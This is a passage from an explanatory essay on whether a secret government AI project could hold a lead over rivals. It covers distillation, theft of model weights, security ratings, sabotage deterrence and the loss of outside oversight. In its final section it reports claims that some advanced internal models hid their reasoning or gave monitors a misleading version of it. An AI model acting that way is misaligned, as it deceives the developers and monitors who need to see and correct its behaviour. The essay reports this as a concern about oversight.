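OpenAI therefore kept the details of its method secret, but the secrecy protected it for less than five months. DeepSeek's paper then described a method that others could follow. The 19 weeks are the time between the two companies' releases, and DeepSeek took longer than that to match OpenAI if it began work before September. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* mentions speculation that distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, explains DeepSeek's progress in 2025. OpenAI hid its model's full reasoning, which would have made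 distillation harder, but not impossible.

A secret project would give rivals less help. OpenAI's announcement showed that the approach worked, much as Hiroshima did for the atomic bomb, and a secret project would make no such announcement. It would also have no public customers, so rivals could not distil its model through them or buy records of their conversations with it. American agencies have accused six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that foreign buyers also purchase records of other people's conversations with American models.

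But a laboratory that keeps a method secret can't stop a rival from having the same idea. Pachocki writes that researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. A rival might overlook the secret method for that long, or might find it within a week.

### Stealing a trained model

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, which is less than intruders reportedly copied from the F-35 programme. The stolen F-35 files were not enough to build an aircraft, but a thief with enough chips and the software to run the model could start using stolen weights almost at once. The thief would not need to repeat the training or learn the developer's tacit skills, at least until they wanted a better model.

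The RAND Corporation rates the protection of weights on a scale from 1 to 5. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Level 3 may be enough against criminals, but Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, said it was well below what the companies would need against China.

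Anthropic had conceded much of this in its August risk report. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), the company said that its security was insufficient against government hackers using advanced techniques and against sophisticated insiders, and that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. This makes the leaked ratings more credible, although Anthropic had an interest in saying that its competitors were no better.

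Rosen said that stronger security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures could slow research. A government project might accept the delay more readily than a company with competitors, but it would still have to trust its own staff. Klaus Fuchs worked at Los Alamos for almost two years and passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union despite the site's military security.

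### Proposals for a government project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. The recommendation, made in a public report, was about funding and urgency more than secrecy. The idea had already spread in Silicon Valley. The Free Press's *Who Should Control AI's Most Dangerous Secrets?* recalls that in June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, presented AI as the most important security challenge since the atomic bomb.

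*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) drew on interviews with over 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, AI researchers and data centre builders. It concluded that setting up and securing such a project would not be easy. According to SoylentNews, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in early 2026 that it might be better if the government built such AI, though he did not think nationalization was very likely.

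The government's AI programmes have been public and fairly small. The Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, has been compared to the Manhattan Project, but its budget is $1 billion, half of it from Japan, according to CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than six days. The "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced in October 2026 is a task force that will consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A project that could overtake the leading companies would need either far more money than these programmes have or the use of the companies' own data centres.

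The best-known objection comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that rivals would not let the United States finish a Manhattan Project for AI. In Pruet and colleagues' summary, it would be an unacceptable threat that one state could dominate the others or lose control of its AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to respond with sabotage, from cyberattacks on training runs to, in the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction".

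The argument about sabotage depends on rivals discovering a project in time. China would almost certainly notice a new desert complex that drew a gigawatt, but it might miss a secret project inside a commercial data centre. Hiding a project this way would make it harder to sabotage, but would not necessarily make the world safer. A government that can't tell what is happening inside a rival's data centres may assume the worst, as Team B did when it found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines.

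### Whether a short secret lead could matter

A few months' head start could be valuable if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose the leader's AI makes research $s$ times as fast for $T$ months, while rivals continue at the old pace. The leader's advantage, measured in months of ordinary progress, then grows by

$$(s-1)\,T$$

If rivals take four months to discover and reproduce the new methods, doubling the leader's pace adds four months to its lead, a fivefold increase adds 16 months, and a tenfold increase adds three years. Secrecy could therefore matter much more than it did for reasoning models, because each extra month before rivals discovered the methods would give the leader several months of progress.

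Pachocki thinks AI-led research could produce an "avalanche" of fundamental advances as soon as 2027. He says OpenAI's progress on its prediction measure accelerated steeply in 2026, but he attributes most of this to long-term research and investment in computing, and only part to automation. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) finds evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but considers it less clear how much that would speed up progress in AI itself. A laboratory with a thousand AI researchers might still have to wait for chips to run their experiments, which would keep $s$ low.

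Code-breaking could make a short lead valuable even without this acceleration. American officials said in late 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break certain encryption standards, according to Free Press Journal. The National Security Agency and other officials cautioned that the risk was not immediate and widespread, Daily Sabah reports. Governments already store intercepted messages they hope to read later. A state that secretly gained the ability to decrypt them could read years of them, much as the Soviet Union read American naval traffic with John Walker's keys. Once its rivals found out, they could protect new messages with stronger encryption but could not take back the old ones.

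One argument against a lasting secret lead is that a rival needs only one way of catching up to work. It could notice the data centre, recruit an employee, steal the weights or have the same idea. If each of these four methods had an independent 30 per cent chance of working within six months, the secret would have only a 24 per cent chance of surviving that long ($0.7^4 \approx 0.24$). The 30 per cent is invented, and a careful project might reduce those chances. It is also easier to keep a secret for six months than for the nine years between the start of the stealth programme and the F-117's entry into service. The case for a decisive secret lead is therefore stronger if AI research speeds up suddenly than if it speeds up over several years, which would give rivals time to find out.

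### The cost to outside oversight

A model that never leaves the laboratory also avoids most outside testing. In 2026 Trump signed an order under which companies voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to review a model before its public release, according to CoinGeek. The order does not obviously prompt a review of a model that a company never plans to release. The government could also lack access to such a model. When a developer asked whether OpenAI's contracts would force it to give the Defense Department an artificial general intelligence, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said no.

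Outside checks matter more if developers can't fully monitor their own models. Mills' sources said that some advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or given monitors a misleading version of it. Anthropic told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, has called for giving independent evaluators access to developers' internal systems. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that, after her article appeared, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm.

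A classified project would make all of this harder. Employees who spoke to a journalist could go to prison, and evaluators would need security clearances from the government whose work they were judging. The government could brief a few members of Congress, as the Pentagon did for the B-2, but those members would need technical help to recognize a dangerous model. Compartmentalization could also keep warnings from the people who needed them, as it did with the uranium workers at Oak Ridge.
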